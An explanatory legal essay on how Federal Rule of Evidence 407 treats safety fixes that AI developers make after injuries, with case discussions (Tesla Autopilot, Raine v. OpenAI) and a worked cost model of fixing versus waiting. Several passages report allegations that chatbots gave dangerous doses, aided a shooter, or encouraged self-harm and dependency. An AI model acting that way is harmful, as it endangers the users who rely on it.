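# Federal Rule of Evidence 407 and AI Developers' Incentives to Fix Hazards

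## What Rule 407 says and why it exists

Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which govern proof in US federal courts, a person injured by a product generally cannot use the company's later safety improvements to that product to prove that the company was at fault. Lawyers call such an improvement a subsequent remedial measure, meaning a step taken after an injury that would have made the injury less likely had it been taken earlier.

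Suppose a man asks a chatbot how much of a herbal supplement he can take with his heart medicine. The chatbot gives a dangerously high figure, he follows it, and he ends up in hospital. Two weeks later the developer adds a filter that catches questions about mixing medicines and declines to give doses, along with an on-screen notice that the chatbot's medical answers may be wrong. The man sues in federal court. His lawyer wants to tell the jury about these changes and argue that if the developer could build the filter in two weeks, it could have built it before anyone got hurt. Most people would find that argument persuasive, but Rule 407 will probably keep the jury from hearing it.

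### The claims behind the lawsuit

The man can sue on more than one legal theory, and the wording of the rule follows those theories closely.

Negligence is failure to take the care that a reasonable person or company would have taken. *A Proposal to Amend Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence* (Ruebner and Goryunov, 2007) lists four things that the plaintiff must prove: the defendant had a duty not to expose him to a foreseeable risk, it breached that duty, the breach caused the damage, and there was actual damage. In the chatbot case, the parties would mostly dispute breach, which concerns the time before the man typed his question: whether the developer tested the model on questions about drug interactions, whether it knew that the model sometimes made up doses, and what a careful company would have done with that knowledge.

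Under strict product liability, a manufacturer is liable for injuries from a defective product even if it exercised all possible care (Richardson, 1996, *The Proposed Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 407*). The plaintiff must instead show a defect in the design, manufacture or warnings. A design defect is a fault in the product's plan, so every copy has it. In the example, the man would say that the developer released a chatbot with no check on medical doses. Failure to warn means that the maker did not tell users about a danger, and the man would use the missing notice as evidence of that. A manufacturing defect is a fault in one copy that departs from the plan. It matters less for software, though a corrupted model file on a single server might count. The example assumes that a court would treat a chatbot as a "product", which is a separate question.

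Negligence and strict liability are closer than their definitions suggest. Richardson points out that the strict standard in practice applies a test of reasonableness, and Ruebner and Goryunov cite a federal appeals court that saw no practical difference between the two theories in design cases. Even so, for about twenty years, whether some juries heard about a repair depended on the distinction.

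### What the rule bars and what it allows

The current text, in the U.S. Code's *Rule 407*, forbids using a later measure to prove that the defendant was negligent, that it engaged in culpable conduct, that its product or the product's design was defective, or that the product needed a warning or instructions. These match the man's claims almost one for one, so he cannot offer the filter to show that the developer was careless or that the chatbot was defective without it, and he cannot offer the notice to show that the chatbot needed one. "Culpable conduct," a looser phrase for blameworthy behaviour, keeps him from making the same argument under another name.

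*Limiting Limited Liability* (McQuillan, 2023) recounts a very similar case. After foot surgery, Denise Chlopek wore a cooling device continuously because nothing on its label advised against it. The cold destroyed tissue around her toe, and she lost most of the toe. The manufacturer later changed the label to caution against more than twelve hours of use a day. Chlopek wanted the jury to see the new label, but the trial court refused, and in 2007 a federal appeals court upheld the refusal.

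Rule 407 covers much more than physical repairs. The Advisory Committee, the group of judges, lawyers and professors who drafted the federal rules, wrote in its 1972 note that courts had already excluded evidence of new safety devices, changes in company rules and the dismissal of employees. The committee considered the new wording broad enough to cover all of these. For an AI developer, the covered measures might include retraining a model, setting up a review board or firing the manager who approved the launch.

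But a court may admit the same filter for other purposes, and the rule gives examples. One is impeachment, which means contradicting a witness or attacking the witness's credibility. The others are proving who owned the thing that did the harm, who controlled it, or whether the precaution was feasible, but only if the defendant disputes the point. So if the developer's engineer swears that no filter could have caught the man's question, the man's lawyer may be able to introduce the filter as evidence. If the developer concedes that a filter was possible, the lawyer can't use it to prove feasibility. Judges differ over how broadly to read these exceptions. Even when one applies, Rule 403 lets a judge exclude evidence whose power to prejudice or confuse the jury substantially outweighs its value as proof.

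### Two reasons, one stronger than the other

The idea is about a century older than the federal rule. *Subsequent Remedial Contractual Measures* (Sheppard, 2022) traces it to an 1869 English railway case, *Hart v. Lancashire & Yorkshire Railway*, in which a judge, Baron Bramwell, called it "barbarous" to treat a new precaution as evidence against the person who took it. He wrote that this would mean holding that, "because the world gets wiser as it gets older," it must have been foolish before.

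American courts rejected this at first but later accepted it. Boyko and Vacca (2007), in *Who Knew?*, quote an 1883 Minnesota decision about repairs to a railway switch that extended the argument. The court reasoned that a person may have used all the care the law required and still add safeguards after an unexpected accident, and that more careful people are more likely to do so. A jury that treats the repair as a confession may therefore be mistaking a sign of care for an admission of negligence. The court also worried that treating repairs as admissions would give people a reason to remain negligent.

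The U.S. Supreme Court settled the matter for the federal courts in *Columbia & Puget Sound R. Co. v. Hawthorne* (1892). A man was operating a sawmill machine in Washington Territory when a pulley weighing about fifty pounds came off its shaft and fell on him. Only a common nut, screwed on the end of a pipe, had held it on. After the accident, the company ran a rod through the shaft, put nuts on the end of the rod, and fixed planks underneath to stop the pulleys from falling. The trial judge let the jury hear about these changes, saying that the law was "quite well settled" in favour of admitting such evidence, and the jury awarded $10,000. The Supreme Court held that a later alteration is not competent evidence of negligence in the original construction. Boyko and Vacca report that the Court counted only Pennsylvania and Kansas as taking the other view, and found their reasons unsatisfactory.

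In its 1972 note, the Advisory Committee kept both of the old arguments, one about logic and one about incentives, but did not consider them equally strong.

The logical argument for the rule is that a repair is weak proof of fault. The committee wrote that it is "equally consistent with injury by mere accident or through contributory negligence", where contributory negligence means carelessness by the injured person. Suppose, as an invented example, that after a hospitalisation like the man's, 95 of every 100 careful developers and 98 of every 100 careless ones would add a filter. A juror who began at even odds and then learned of the filter should move from 50 percent to about 51 percent in favour of carelessness. Even that small shift makes the evidence relevant under the federal rules, which require only that it have any tendency to make a fact that matters more or less probable. The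 committee conceded that the inference of fault "is still a possible one" and that its weakness alone would not justify excluding the evidence, which is slightly at odds with "equally consistent" a few lines earlier.

The rule therefore rests mainly on incentives, the ground that the committee called "more impressive". In the two weeks after the injury, the developer expects a lawsuit. If the filter would become the centrepiece of the man's case, the developer has a reason to put off building it, while other users go on asking about their medicines. Excluding the evidence removes that reason. The committee described the aim as encouraging people to make things safer "or at least not discouraging them". As a result, juries lose some evidence that has a real, if small, bearing on fault. Richardson writes that Margaret Berger, the committee's reporter in the 1990s, acknowledged that the drafters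 had accepted this loss to encourage repairs. A number of scholars doubt that defendants respond to the incentive as the committee supposed.

Courts often add that jurors will give a repair too much weight. The Supreme Court worried in *Hawthorne* that evidence of a repair would distract the jury from the real issue and prejudice it against the defendant. In terms of the numbers above, the fear is that a juror who should change their estimate by one percentage point will change it by thirty. The 1972 note does not list this concern among the rule's two grounds and leaves such dangers to Rule 403.

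### From 1975 to the present wording

Two earlier attempts to codify the doctrine, in a 1942 model code and a 1953 set of uniform rules, were adopted by few states. Congress codified it as Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which President Ford signed on January 2, 1975, and which took effect that July. McQuillan notes that Rule 407 passed without floor debate. Most states now have a similar rule, though some of these rules don't cover strict liability claims.

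The 1975 text barred later measures as proof of "negligence or culpable conduct" and did not mention defective products. Strict product liability was growing fast, and plaintiffs could argue that the rule did not apply to them because they were trying to prove only a defect. Two federal appeals courts accepted this argument. Most did not, reasoning that a manufacturer deciding whether to redesign a machine has the same reason to hesitate whichever theory the next plaintiff chooses. In the chatbot case, the minority view would have given the developer almost no protection, since the man could have dropped his negligence claim, sued for a design defect and introduced the filter as evidence.

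An amendment that took effect on December 1, 1997 adopted the majority view by also barring the use of later measures to prove product defects or missing warnings.

The 1997 amendment also made clear that the measure must come after the injury. The old text covered measures taken "after an event", and courts disagreed about which event counted. Some took it to be the sale or manufacture of the product, and so protected fixes made before anybody was hurt. Ruebner and Goryunov describe one such case, in which the maker of a hydraulic press began attaching warning labels after selling the press but before the accident, and the court excluded the labels. Under the amended rule, if the developer had released its filter in March and the man had been harmed in April while using an older version of the app, Rule 407 would not cover the filter.

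Richardson thinks this was a mistake, and so do Ruebner and Goryunov. They argue that a rule meant to encourage safety should protect a company that fixes a hazard before the first injury at least as well as one that waits for an injury. Their point has force for software, where developers release fixes continually, many of them before any known harm. The committee left evidence of fixes made before an injury to the ordinary rules on relevance and prejudice, under which a judge may exclude it but does not have to.

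The list of four forbidden purposes comes from a 2011 rewording, part of a project to put all the evidence rules into plainer English. The committee wrote that it did not intend the rewording to change any ruling. The U.S. Code's *Rule 407. Subsequent Remedial Measures* has the same wording in a copy last checked for updates in September 2025.

### Inadmissible does not mean secret

Rule 407 limits what evidence a jury may hear and how the jury may use it. The man can still sue the developer and win on other evidence, such as complaints from earlier users, test results from before the launch, or expert testimony that competing chatbots already refused to give doses.

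Rule 407 also does not stop his lawyer from getting documents about the filter during discovery, the stage before trial in which each side must hand over relevant documents. The legal guide Chambers' *Litigation 2026* (2026) explains that, under the federal rules of civil procedure, a party can demand any unprivileged material that is relevant to a claim or defence and proportional to the needs of the case, even if it is inadmissible. In *Olsen et al v. United States*, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California granted the plaintiffs' discovery request. Quoting an earlier decision, it wrote that Rule 407 "governs admissibility" and "does not preclude discovery", and it noted that inadmissible material often leads to admissible evidence.

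In the chatbot case, the man's lawyer could ask for the work order for the filter, the engineers' messages about it, and the tests they ran with and without it. The jury might see none of these, but the lawyer would know what the developer had changed and when, and would be ready to challenge any developer witness who claimed that nothing could have been done. The same files might also contain a bug report from three months before the injury, in which a tester flagged the same wrong dose. Rule 407 covers only measures taken after the injury, so it gives the developer no ground for keeping that report from the jury.

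## How to decide whether a fix to an AI system can be used in court

Whether a jury hears about a fix usually depends on five questions. They are best asked in order, because an early answer can make the rest unnecessary. For example, if the court's own rule doesn't cover the plaintiff's claim, the parties don't need to argue about when the fix was made.

### Which court's rule applies?

Rule 407 binds only federal courts. Many injury claims in those courts rest on state law, often because the two sides come from different states. *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers* (Rinkerman, 2026) describes one such suit, *Joshi v. OpenAI*. A woman whose family member died in a shooting at Florida State University sued in a Florida federal court, alleging that ChatGPT had helped the gunman plan the attack. Her claims include negligence and strict product liability.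 In such a case, the federal court applies state law on negligence and product defects but generally uses the federal rules of evidence.

State courts use their own rules, and some of these protect developers much less. The Hawaii Rules of Evidence, like the federal rule, bar a later measure as proof of negligence, but they allow it as proof of a "dangerous defect in products liability cases". In California, *Ault v. International Harvester* held that the state's bar does not apply to strict liability claims. If the man who took too much of the herbal supplement sued in a California state court, his lawyer could use the new filter to show that the chatbot was defective, but not that the developer was negligent. The judge would have to tell jurors to consider the filter on one claim and ignore it on the other, which could be hard for them to do.

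The choice of court already matters for OpenAI, because two juries may consider the same deaths, and the same later changes to ChatGPT, under different rules of evidence. In December 2025, Emily Lyons sued the company in federal court in California over a man who killed his mother and then himself, allegedly under ChatGPT's influence. A related case is pending in state court. In April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause the federal suit (Courthouse News, *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*).

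### Is it a measure?

Rule 407 covers measures that would have made an earlier injury less likely. *"Remedial Measures" Defined*, a section of a legal treatise, lists design changes, new warnings, and discipline of the employee who caused the injury as examples. It also cites a railway case about a memo to staff, written months after an accident, with instructions to enforce a policy against leaving rail cars near a crossing.

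A filter or a retrained model easily counts as a design change, and an on-screen notice as a warning. Parental controls resemble an added safety device. Withdrawing a model should count too, because the model can't harm anyone once nobody can use it.

The measure does not have to eliminate the hazard. This matters for AI because, as Musser, Spring and colleagues (2023) explain in *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, removing a security flaw from a model may be impossible or may require expensive retraining, which can make the model worse at ordinary tasks. They expect developers to reduce many risks without eliminating them. A filter that catches only seven in ten dangerous questions about doses would still have made the man's injury less likely.

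Rule 407 applies only to a measure that would have made the injury in the lawsuit less likely. Parental controls would not have helped an adult who was injured after asking an AI system about his heart medicine, so the rule would not exclude evidence of them at his trial. The judge could still exclude that evidence as irrelevant because it would prove almost nothing in his case.

Updates the developer planned before the injury are harder to classify. Suppose the developer was already training a model that refused to give doses, and released it on schedule two weeks after the man went to hospital. A Hawaii court held in 2007 that a measure planned before the event is not "remedial", because nobody intended it as a response. The text of the federal rule does not require that intent. In the case of Denise Chlopek, who was injured by the cooling device, the federal appeals court considered the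 manufacturer's reason for changing the label irrelevant. The scheduled model would therefore have a better chance of protection in federal court.

Courts generally do not treat a study of what went wrong as a "measure" under Rule 407. If the engineers investigate why the chatbot gave the dangerous dose, the jury may see their report even though it never hears about the filter they added as a result. Courts usually reason that a report makes nobody safer until someone acts on it. This is awkward for developers, because a careful investigation is often the first step towards a good fix.

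### Did it come after this plaintiff's injury?

In a hypothetical case, a developer releases a model on March 1, and it injures person A on April 1. The developer issues a patch on May 1. On June 1, the model injures person B, who is using an unpatched copy. Both A and B sue in federal court.

A cannot use the patch to prove fault, because it came a month after A's injury. Rule 407 does not apply in B's case, because the patch came a month before B's injury. The developer wrote it in response to an earlier accident, but only the injury B is suing over counts. B's lawyer can argue that the developer knew about the hazard and had a remedy by May 1, yet the dangerous version was still in use in June. The developer can reply that it did what it could to distribute the patch, or ask the judge to exclude the evidence under Rule 403 as more prejudicial than useful.

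A hosted model runs on the developer's or a provider's servers, so there may never be a person B. The developer updates the servers on May 1, and everyone who opens the chatbot the next morning gets the patched version. A few people may still be exposed, such as customers of a business that has chosen to stay on an older version.

Users download an open-weight model and run it themselves. Its developer can publish a patched version but cannot change the copies people already have, some of which may stay in use for years. Musser and colleagues point out that a fix also may not work well on copies that organizations have trained further. Rule 407 thus protects the developer from having the patch used as evidence of fault by people hurt before its release, but not by people whom old copies hurt later, and the number of people hurt later can keep growing.

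It is harder to tell whether a fix came after an injury when the injury develops slowly. Several people suing OpenAI in California allege that ChatGPT fostered a harmful psychological dependency. If a developer changes its model while such a dependency is developing, the change comes after part of the harm and before the rest. The text of Rule 407 does not settle whether a judge should exclude evidence of that change.

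### Who made the fix, and did they have a choice?

Rule 407 does not specify who must have made the fix, but federal courts have generally refused to apply it to fixes by people outside the lawsuit. Such people have no reason to fear the evidence, so they don't need the rule to encourage them to make fixes. This often matters for AI, where one company may build a model and another may offer it to the public. Suppose a hospital runs an open-weight model in its patient app and adds a filter after the model harms a patient. If the patient sues only the model's developer, the jury will probably hear about the hospital's filter.

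Some federal courts have made a similar exception for fixes that a government agency ordered. The rule can't influence a company's decision to make a fix if the company has to make it anyway. But it isn't always clear whether a company had a choice. In the car industry, for example, US manufacturers must recall vehicles with safety defects, and many recalls are now software updates sent over the air. Adam Raviv, a former chief counsel of the federal road safety agency, counts five such recalls in 2020 and 24 in 2024, with the 2024 recalls covering about 6.8 million vehicles. Manufacturers must treat an update as a recall if it addresses an unreasonable risk to safety. Because that can be hard to judge, Raviv suggests that they consider treating doubtful updates as recalls. This is sensible advice for dealing with regulators, but a plaintiff might later argue that by calling the update a recall,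 the company admitted it had to make the fix.

OpenAI could face the same argument. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued the company in October 2026 and that Florida had sued in June. If a court in one of those cases ordered a new safeguard, private plaintiffs could argue that OpenAI had not chosen to add it. If OpenAI accepted the safeguard in a settlement, it would be less clear whether the company had chosen it.

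### What is the plaintiff using it to prove?

If Rule 407 covers the fix, the plaintiff must offer it as evidence for some purpose other than proving fault. Ownership and control are rarely in doubt when a company runs its own chatbot, so lawyers mostly argue about feasibility and impeachment.

The feasibility exception applies only if the developer disputes feasibility, so the developer can avoid the exception by conceding that it could have built the filter. It can still argue that a reasonable company would not have done so.

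Many disputes fall in between. Suppose the developer agrees that a filter was possible but says it would have blocked too many harmless questions. If "feasible" means only technically possible, the developer has not disputed feasibility. But if it also means practical, the filter's success on the live chatbot directly rebuts the developer's claim, and the jury may hear about it. AI developers are likely to face this problem because many safeguards make a model less useful for something else.

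The use of later fixes to impeach, or contradict, a witness also needs limits. Nearly every defence witness will testify that the product was reasonably safe, and a later fix casts at least a little doubt on that. If that were enough to admit the fix, plaintiffs could get around Rule 407 in almost every trial. Judges therefore tend to look for a more direct contradiction. For example, a new filter may contradict an engineer who testifies that nobody could have made the chatbot any safer, but not one who testifies that the team tested the model carefully.

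Defendants can also bring up their fixes themselves. In a Los Angeles trial over social media addiction, Meta and Google said they already had settings and safeguards to protect young users, according to Bloomberg Government's *Social Media Trial Sparks Reckoning for Product Design*. A company that relies on its safeguards in this way gives the plaintiff a reason to ask when it added them.

### Benavides v. Tesla

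A case about Tesla's driver-assistance system, Autopilot, shows how a federal judge applied Rule 407 to software that a company could update remotely. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when it hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The Tahoe struck and killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured Dillon Angulo. Benavides Leon's estate sued in Florida state court. Tesla moved the case to federal court, where the judge combined it with Angulo's suit. The claims left for trial were that Autopilot's design was defective and that Tesla had failed to warn of its dangers.

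In December 2023, more than four years after the crash, Tesla carried out a recall through a software update that, among other things, made the car alert drivers more often. Tesla asked the court to keep the jury from hearing about the recall and all its other changes to Autopilot since the crash. Judge Beth Bloom of the US District Court for the Southern District of Florida ruled on June 30, 2025, two weeks before the trial was due to start. Her ruling is in the *Omnibus Order on Parties' Motions in Limine* (motions in limine are requests to settle before trial what the jury may hear).

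The plaintiffs accepted that the recall might be a subsequent remedial measure but wanted to use it to show feasibility. Bloom allowed this because Tesla maintained that Autopilot was state of the art, which in her view put the feasibility of the plaintiffs' proposed changes "plainly in dispute". In a footnote, however, she called the issue largely moot because Tesla had said in a filing that it did not dispute the feasibility of the update.

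These two passages are hard to reconcile. If Tesla disputed nothing, the plaintiffs had no reason under the feasibility exception to mention the recall. Perhaps Bloom meant to allow the evidence if Tesla's witnesses contradicted the concession, but she did not explain. An AI developer's lawyers might still conclude that if the company concedes a fix was feasible, its witnesses should be careful about calling the old version state of the art.

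Bloom excluded the other changes to Autopilot as proof of Tesla's culpability. But the plaintiffs were also seeking punitive damages, which punish especially bad conduct, and she allowed them to argue that Tesla had failed to respond after other crashes put it on notice of the defect. Rule 407 did not bar this argument, because the rule covers only measures that someone has taken. The other crashes had to be similar enough to this one, and for each, Bloom required details such as the car's model, the differences between the versions of Autopilot, and whether the system was on.

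So courts treat evidence of fixing a hazard and evidence of leaving it alone in opposite ways. A developer that adds a filter soon after an injury can usually keep the injured man's lawyer from using the filter as proof of fault. If the developer instead receives ten more reports of dangerous doses and does nothing, the lawyer may be able to read those reports to the jury in support of punitive damages.

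The similarity requirement, however, gives chatbot developers some room to object. Tesla wanted to exclude evidence of crashes involving different hardware or software versions of Autopilot. A chatbot developer could likewise argue that a complaint about an older model concerned a different system, or that the user had asked a different kind of question.

The jury found against Tesla and, according to the company's post-trial motion of August 2025, awarded $200 million in punitive damages and $42.3 million in compensation. Tesla asked the court to overturn the verdict, reduce the award or order a new trial. The motion's section on errors in admitting evidence has three headings: data-related evidence, statements by Elon Musk, and accidents that Tesla considered dissimilar. None concerns the recall. Tesla seems to have worried more about the other accidents, on which the argument about failing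 to fix the defect depended, than about the recall.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Sixteen-year-old Adam Raine died by suicide in April 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court that August. Their case involves changes OpenAI made to ChatGPT before and after his death.

Adam's family alleges that OpenAI loosened its safeguards in the year before he died, as Ostrovsky (2025) reports in *OpenAI Removed Safeguards Before Teen's Suicide, Amended Lawsuit Claims*. In July 2022, OpenAI's guidelines told the model to refuse conversations about self-harm. In May 2024, the company instead told the model not to "change or quit the conversation", while still forbidding it to encourage self-harm. Two months before Adam's death, OpenAI introduced a list of disallowed content that omitted self-harm.

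None of these changes is a remedial measure, because they came before the injury and, if the family is right, made it more likely. Rule 407 therefore does not stop the family from using them to prove fault. The 2022 guidelines may also help show, without evidence of a later fix, that refusing such conversations was feasible.

OpenAI added parental controls in September 2025, five months after Adam died. A federal court would probably treat them as a subsequent remedial measure and exclude evidence of them as proof of negligence or a defect. But the Raines are in a California court, and *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) notes that they are suing under strict product liability. On that claim, the *Ault* decision would let them use the controls as evidence that the earlier design was defective. On a negligence claim, they would have to offer the controls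 for another purpose, such as proving feasibility or impeaching a witness.

The argument from *Ault* works only if ChatGPT is a product. According to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), OpenAI contends that it is a service, which would take it outside product liability law, and the question is still open. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over another teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida treated a chatbot app as a product, at least for claims about defects in the app rather than the ideas expressed in it. Rinkerman reports that the parties announced a settlement in January 2026.

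In February 2026, the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) grouped the Raines' case with eleven others, over the objection of Adam's father, and paused them all until a trial judge took over. By December 1, the combined proceeding had grown to 33 suits before Judge Ethan Schulman.

One of the newer suits involves a real counterpart to person B. Charbel Habib's fifteen-year-old son, Mathias, died in Lebanon in April 2026, about seven months after OpenAI introduced the parental controls, so in his case they are not a later measure. OpenAI could cite them as a sign of care, and the family as a sign that the company knew teenagers were at risk.

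No known ruling in the chatbot cases addresses safety features added after a plaintiff's injury. The social media trials have produced many rulings on evidence. In July 2026, a federal judge rejected all five of Meta's requests to restrict what several states could present (MLex, *Meta loses bid to block evidence from trial against state AGs*, 2026). But no known ruling in those trials addresses later safety features either, so it remains undecided whether a jury may hear about the parental controls in *Raine*.

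## How much the rule changes a developer's decision to fix

The main argument for Rule 407 is that without it, "fear of enhanced liability" could deter a company from taking precautions that are good for society, as Dan Kahan put it in a 2010 *Columbia Law Review* article that McQuillan quotes. Looking only at money, a developer should fix a hazard now if the cost of the fix, plus any losses it adds in pending cases, is less than the liability it avoids by preventing new injuries. Rule 407 mainly affects the added losses in pending cases.

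### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a developer faces 20 claims of $5 million each over a chatbot that recommended dangerous doses. Each plaintiff has a 40 percent chance of winning, so the developer's expected loss is $2 million per claim. If juries learn that the developer has since added a filter, each plaintiff's chance rises to 50 percent, which adds $10 million to the developer's total expected loss.

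Rushing the filter out now costs $1 million. If the developer waits three months, until the 20 cases close, it can include the filter in a scheduled release at no extra cost. But in those three months the chatbot will injure three more people, with an expected liability of $6 million. If the hazard were more common and the chatbot would injure 30 people in that time instead, the expected liability would be $60 million.

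| How often juries hear about the filter | Cost of fixing now | If waiting brings 3 injuries ($6 million) | If waiting brings 30 injuries ($60 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always (no rule) | $11 million | Wait | Fix |
| In half the cases | $6 million | Indifferent | Fix |
| Never (full exclusion) | $1 million | Fix | Fix |

A developer with no protection fixes the chatbot if it expects at least six new injuries, while a fully protected one fixes it if it expects even one. The rule therefore changes the decision only if the expected number is between one and five. It makes the difference at three, for example, but at 30 the developer fixes the chatbot with or without protection, so the rule has no effect on safety.

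The middle row may be the most realistic. *Subsequent Remedial Measures 2000 and Beyond* (Carver, 2000) describes how a manufacturer would have to estimate its exposure by counting the suits it expects in states that admit later fixes, states that exclude them and states where the law is unclear, and then combining the figures. An AI developer that expects many of its cases in California's state courts, where plaintiffs can use a later fix on strict liability claims, can't assume full exclusion. Even in federal court, the rule's exceptions may allow the fix as evidence.

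The table leaves some things out. Without the rule, for example, the three new plaintiffs could also use the filter as evidence once the developer finally added it. Waiting would then cost $7.5 million instead of $6 million, which is still less than $11 million.

### The argument from mass production

The California Supreme Court had something like the 30-injury case in mind when it decided *Ault*. In November 1964, Darrell Ault was a passenger in a Scout, a vehicle made by International Harvester, when it plunged 500 feet into a canyon near Mojave. Ault said that the aluminium alloy gear box had broken from metal fatigue and sent the vehicle out of control, while the company said that the gear box broke on impact. In 1967 the company began making the gear box from malleable iron. The jury heard about the change and awarded Ault $700,000.

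International Harvester argued on appeal that the jury should not have heard that it switched its gearboxes from aluminum to iron after the accident. Mosk, writing for the majority in *Ault v. International Harvester Co.* (1974), rejected this argument. He accepted that a landowner might put off filling a hole in the sidewalk if the repair could be used in court. But a company that makes tens of thousands of units faces many more possible injuries. Mosk called it "manifestly unrealistic" to suggest that such a company would forgo an improvement, and risk "innumerable additional lawsuits" and harm to its public image, to keep one piece of evidence from a jury. He concluded that excluding the evidence only protects such a company from liability and doesn't change its behaviour.

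International Harvester's conduct doesn't settle whether a company would still fix a hazard if the fix could be used as evidence against it. The company changed the metal seven years before the court announced that juries in strict liability cases could hear about such changes, so it may have expected a court to exclude the evidence.

Mosk's reasoning also needs a qualification, because a large producer can have many pending claims as well as many future ones. If the developer in the example had 200 pending claims instead of 20, adding a visible filter without the rule's protection would increase its losses by $100 million, and it would delay the fix even if that meant 30 new injuries. Under the percentages used here, and ignoring the small cost of the fix, an unprotected developer fixes the hazard only if it expects waiting to cause more than one new injury for every four pending claims.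 A developer facing 33 suits, the number in the combined California proceeding against OpenAI on December 1, would therefore fix the hazard without the rule if it expected nine or more new injuries of similar size.

According to the treatise section *§ 13.07 Strict Liability Cases*, some critics also object that Mosk overlooked small manufacturers, which a single lawsuit may put out of business. Others argue that defendants have the same reason to hesitate before making a fix in negligence and strict liability cases, a point that persuaded most federal appeals courts before 1997. This second objection seems right. Mosk's argument is about the size of the producer, but his ruling depends on the legal theory. It therefore allows a fix to be used as evidence against a two-person start-up sued in strict liability over a defective product, but not to prove negligence by a giant company.

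Justice Clark, who dissented, was more concerned about accuracy. Car makers introduce hundreds of changes with each new model, he wrote, many of them to cut costs or increase sales, and it would be absurd to treat each one as an admission of a defect. A jury that hears about only one change may still treat it as decisive. Clark's point applies at least as well to AI models, which developers change more often than car makers change cars.

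### Which AI developers need the incentive

A company whose hosted chatbot answers health questions for millions of people is usually in the position Mosk described. A common fault will keep hurting people, and one server update can stop most of the harm. Lawsuits also tend to last much longer than three months. *Benavides v. Tesla* went to trial more than six years after the crash. A developer that held back a filter for that long could face many new claims.

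Small developers are more likely to resemble the three-injury example. They have fewer users whom the next accident could hurt, and a start-up that one verdict would bankrupt has little financial reason to care about later liability, since it may be out of business by then. A large developer can be in a similar position if the hazard is rare. If a fault appears once in a hundred million conversations, waiting to fix it may bring only one or two new claims, while a few large cases are already heading for trial.

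Developers of open-weight models gain less from a fix, and the rule helps them less. Suppose that, in the three-injury example, a patch reaches only enough users to prevent one of the three injuries. Old copies of the model injure the other two people after the patch comes out, so Rule 407 doesn't stop those two from using the patch as evidence. If the patch raises their chance of winning to 50 percent, their claims cost the developer $5 million. Adding the $1 million fix brings the total to $6 million, the same as the cost of waiting, even if the courts keep the patch out of all 20 pending cases.

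Waiting carries risks beyond lawsuits over new injuries. Users may leave, and regulators may step in, as the state attorneys general suing OpenAI have done. A jury may also award punitive damages against a company that knew about a hazard and didn't fix it. If waiting in the three-injury example also brought a 10 percent chance of a $50 million punitive award, its expected cost would rise from $6 million to $11 million, and even a developer with no protection would be indifferent between fixing and waiting. The punitive award in the Tesla case was four times as large as the one in this example. Such an award would be more likely if the plaintiffs' lawyers obtained a message telling engineers to hold the filter until the trials were over.

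But some fixes cost far more than $1 million. A filter that also blocks harmless questions may drive away paying customers. Waiting costs the developer in the three-injury example only $6 million, so if the filter costs $8 million in lost business, the developer will wait under any rule of evidence, even full exclusion.

Mosk's reasoning is therefore probably right for most serious faults in large hosted systems, if the fix is cheap. Rule 407 is more likely to change a developer's decision when the company is small, the hazard is rare, or many claims are pending and few new ones are likely.

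### What jurors do with a later fix

The worked example assumed that hearing about a fix raises a plaintiff's chance of winning by ten percentage points. *How Evidence of Subsequent Remedial Measures Matters* (Chao 2019) reports two experiments on this effect, which Chao ran with his student Kylie Santos. They recruited more than 1,700 mock jurors online. Each juror watched a 15- to 17-minute narrated presentation in which a judge introduced a case, a lawyer for each side argued it, and the judge explained the law. The jurors then decided whether the defendant was liable and, if so, what damages to award and whether the plaintiff was partly to blame.

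In the first case, a tenant fell down a steep staircase and sued her landlord for negligence. Chao and Santos made five versions, each adding something to the one before:

1. the basic case;
2. the landlord's argument that making the staircase safer had not been feasible;
3. evidence that the landlord later added a landing;
4. a limiting instruction, in which the judge told jurors to use that evidence for one purpose but not another;
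5. an explanation that the rule encourages people to fix problems.

In the second case, a man injured while snowboarding sued the manufacturer over the board's design. The manufacturer argued that the board was as safe as possible while still letting customers choose different bindings. Later versions of the case added evidence of a safer redesign and then the same two kinds of instruction.

Plaintiffs won more often in both cases when jurors heard about the fix. Both effects were statistically significant, though the effect was larger for the staircase than for the snowboard. So defendants have some reason to fear this evidence, as the drafters of Rule 407 supposed.

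In *Rethinking Evidence of Subsequent Remedial Measures*, Chao reports that awards in the snowboard case fell from $310,000 to $259,000 when jurors heard about the redesign, and the share of negligence assigned to the plaintiff rose from 31 to 46 percent. Neither change was statistically significant by itself (p = 0.076 and p = 0.11, against the usual cut-off of 0.05), but the fall in net damages, which take account of both, was significant (p = 0.04). Plaintiffs won more often but received less, so Chao and Santos found no significant difference in the case's overall value.

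They suspect that jurors thought better of a company that had improved its product. Holland & Hart's *If It Ain’t Broke, and You Fix It, Take Care*, a law firm's article for trial lawyers, quotes their guess that damages fall only if the fix makes the defendant "look like a good citizen". They saw no such reduction in the staircase case, so adding a landing to the stairs apparently did not have that effect.

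An effect like this could change the result of the worked example. Suppose the filter raises each plaintiff's chance of winning from 40 to 50 percent but lowers the award from $5 million to $4 million. The average cost of a claim is still $2 million, so the filter adds nothing to the developer's losses in pending cases, and the developer would fix the chatbot even without Rule 407.

This is unreliable because the effect appeared in only one of two cases, and a difference that isn't statistically significant may still be real. The presentations were also much simpler than a trial, and *Empirical Analysis of Juries in Tort Cases* warns that leaving out cross-examination can make mock-jury results a poorer guide to real juries. In addition, a developer bases its decision on what its lawyers expect juries to do. If they expect a visible fix to be costly, the developer may delay it even if they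 are wrong.

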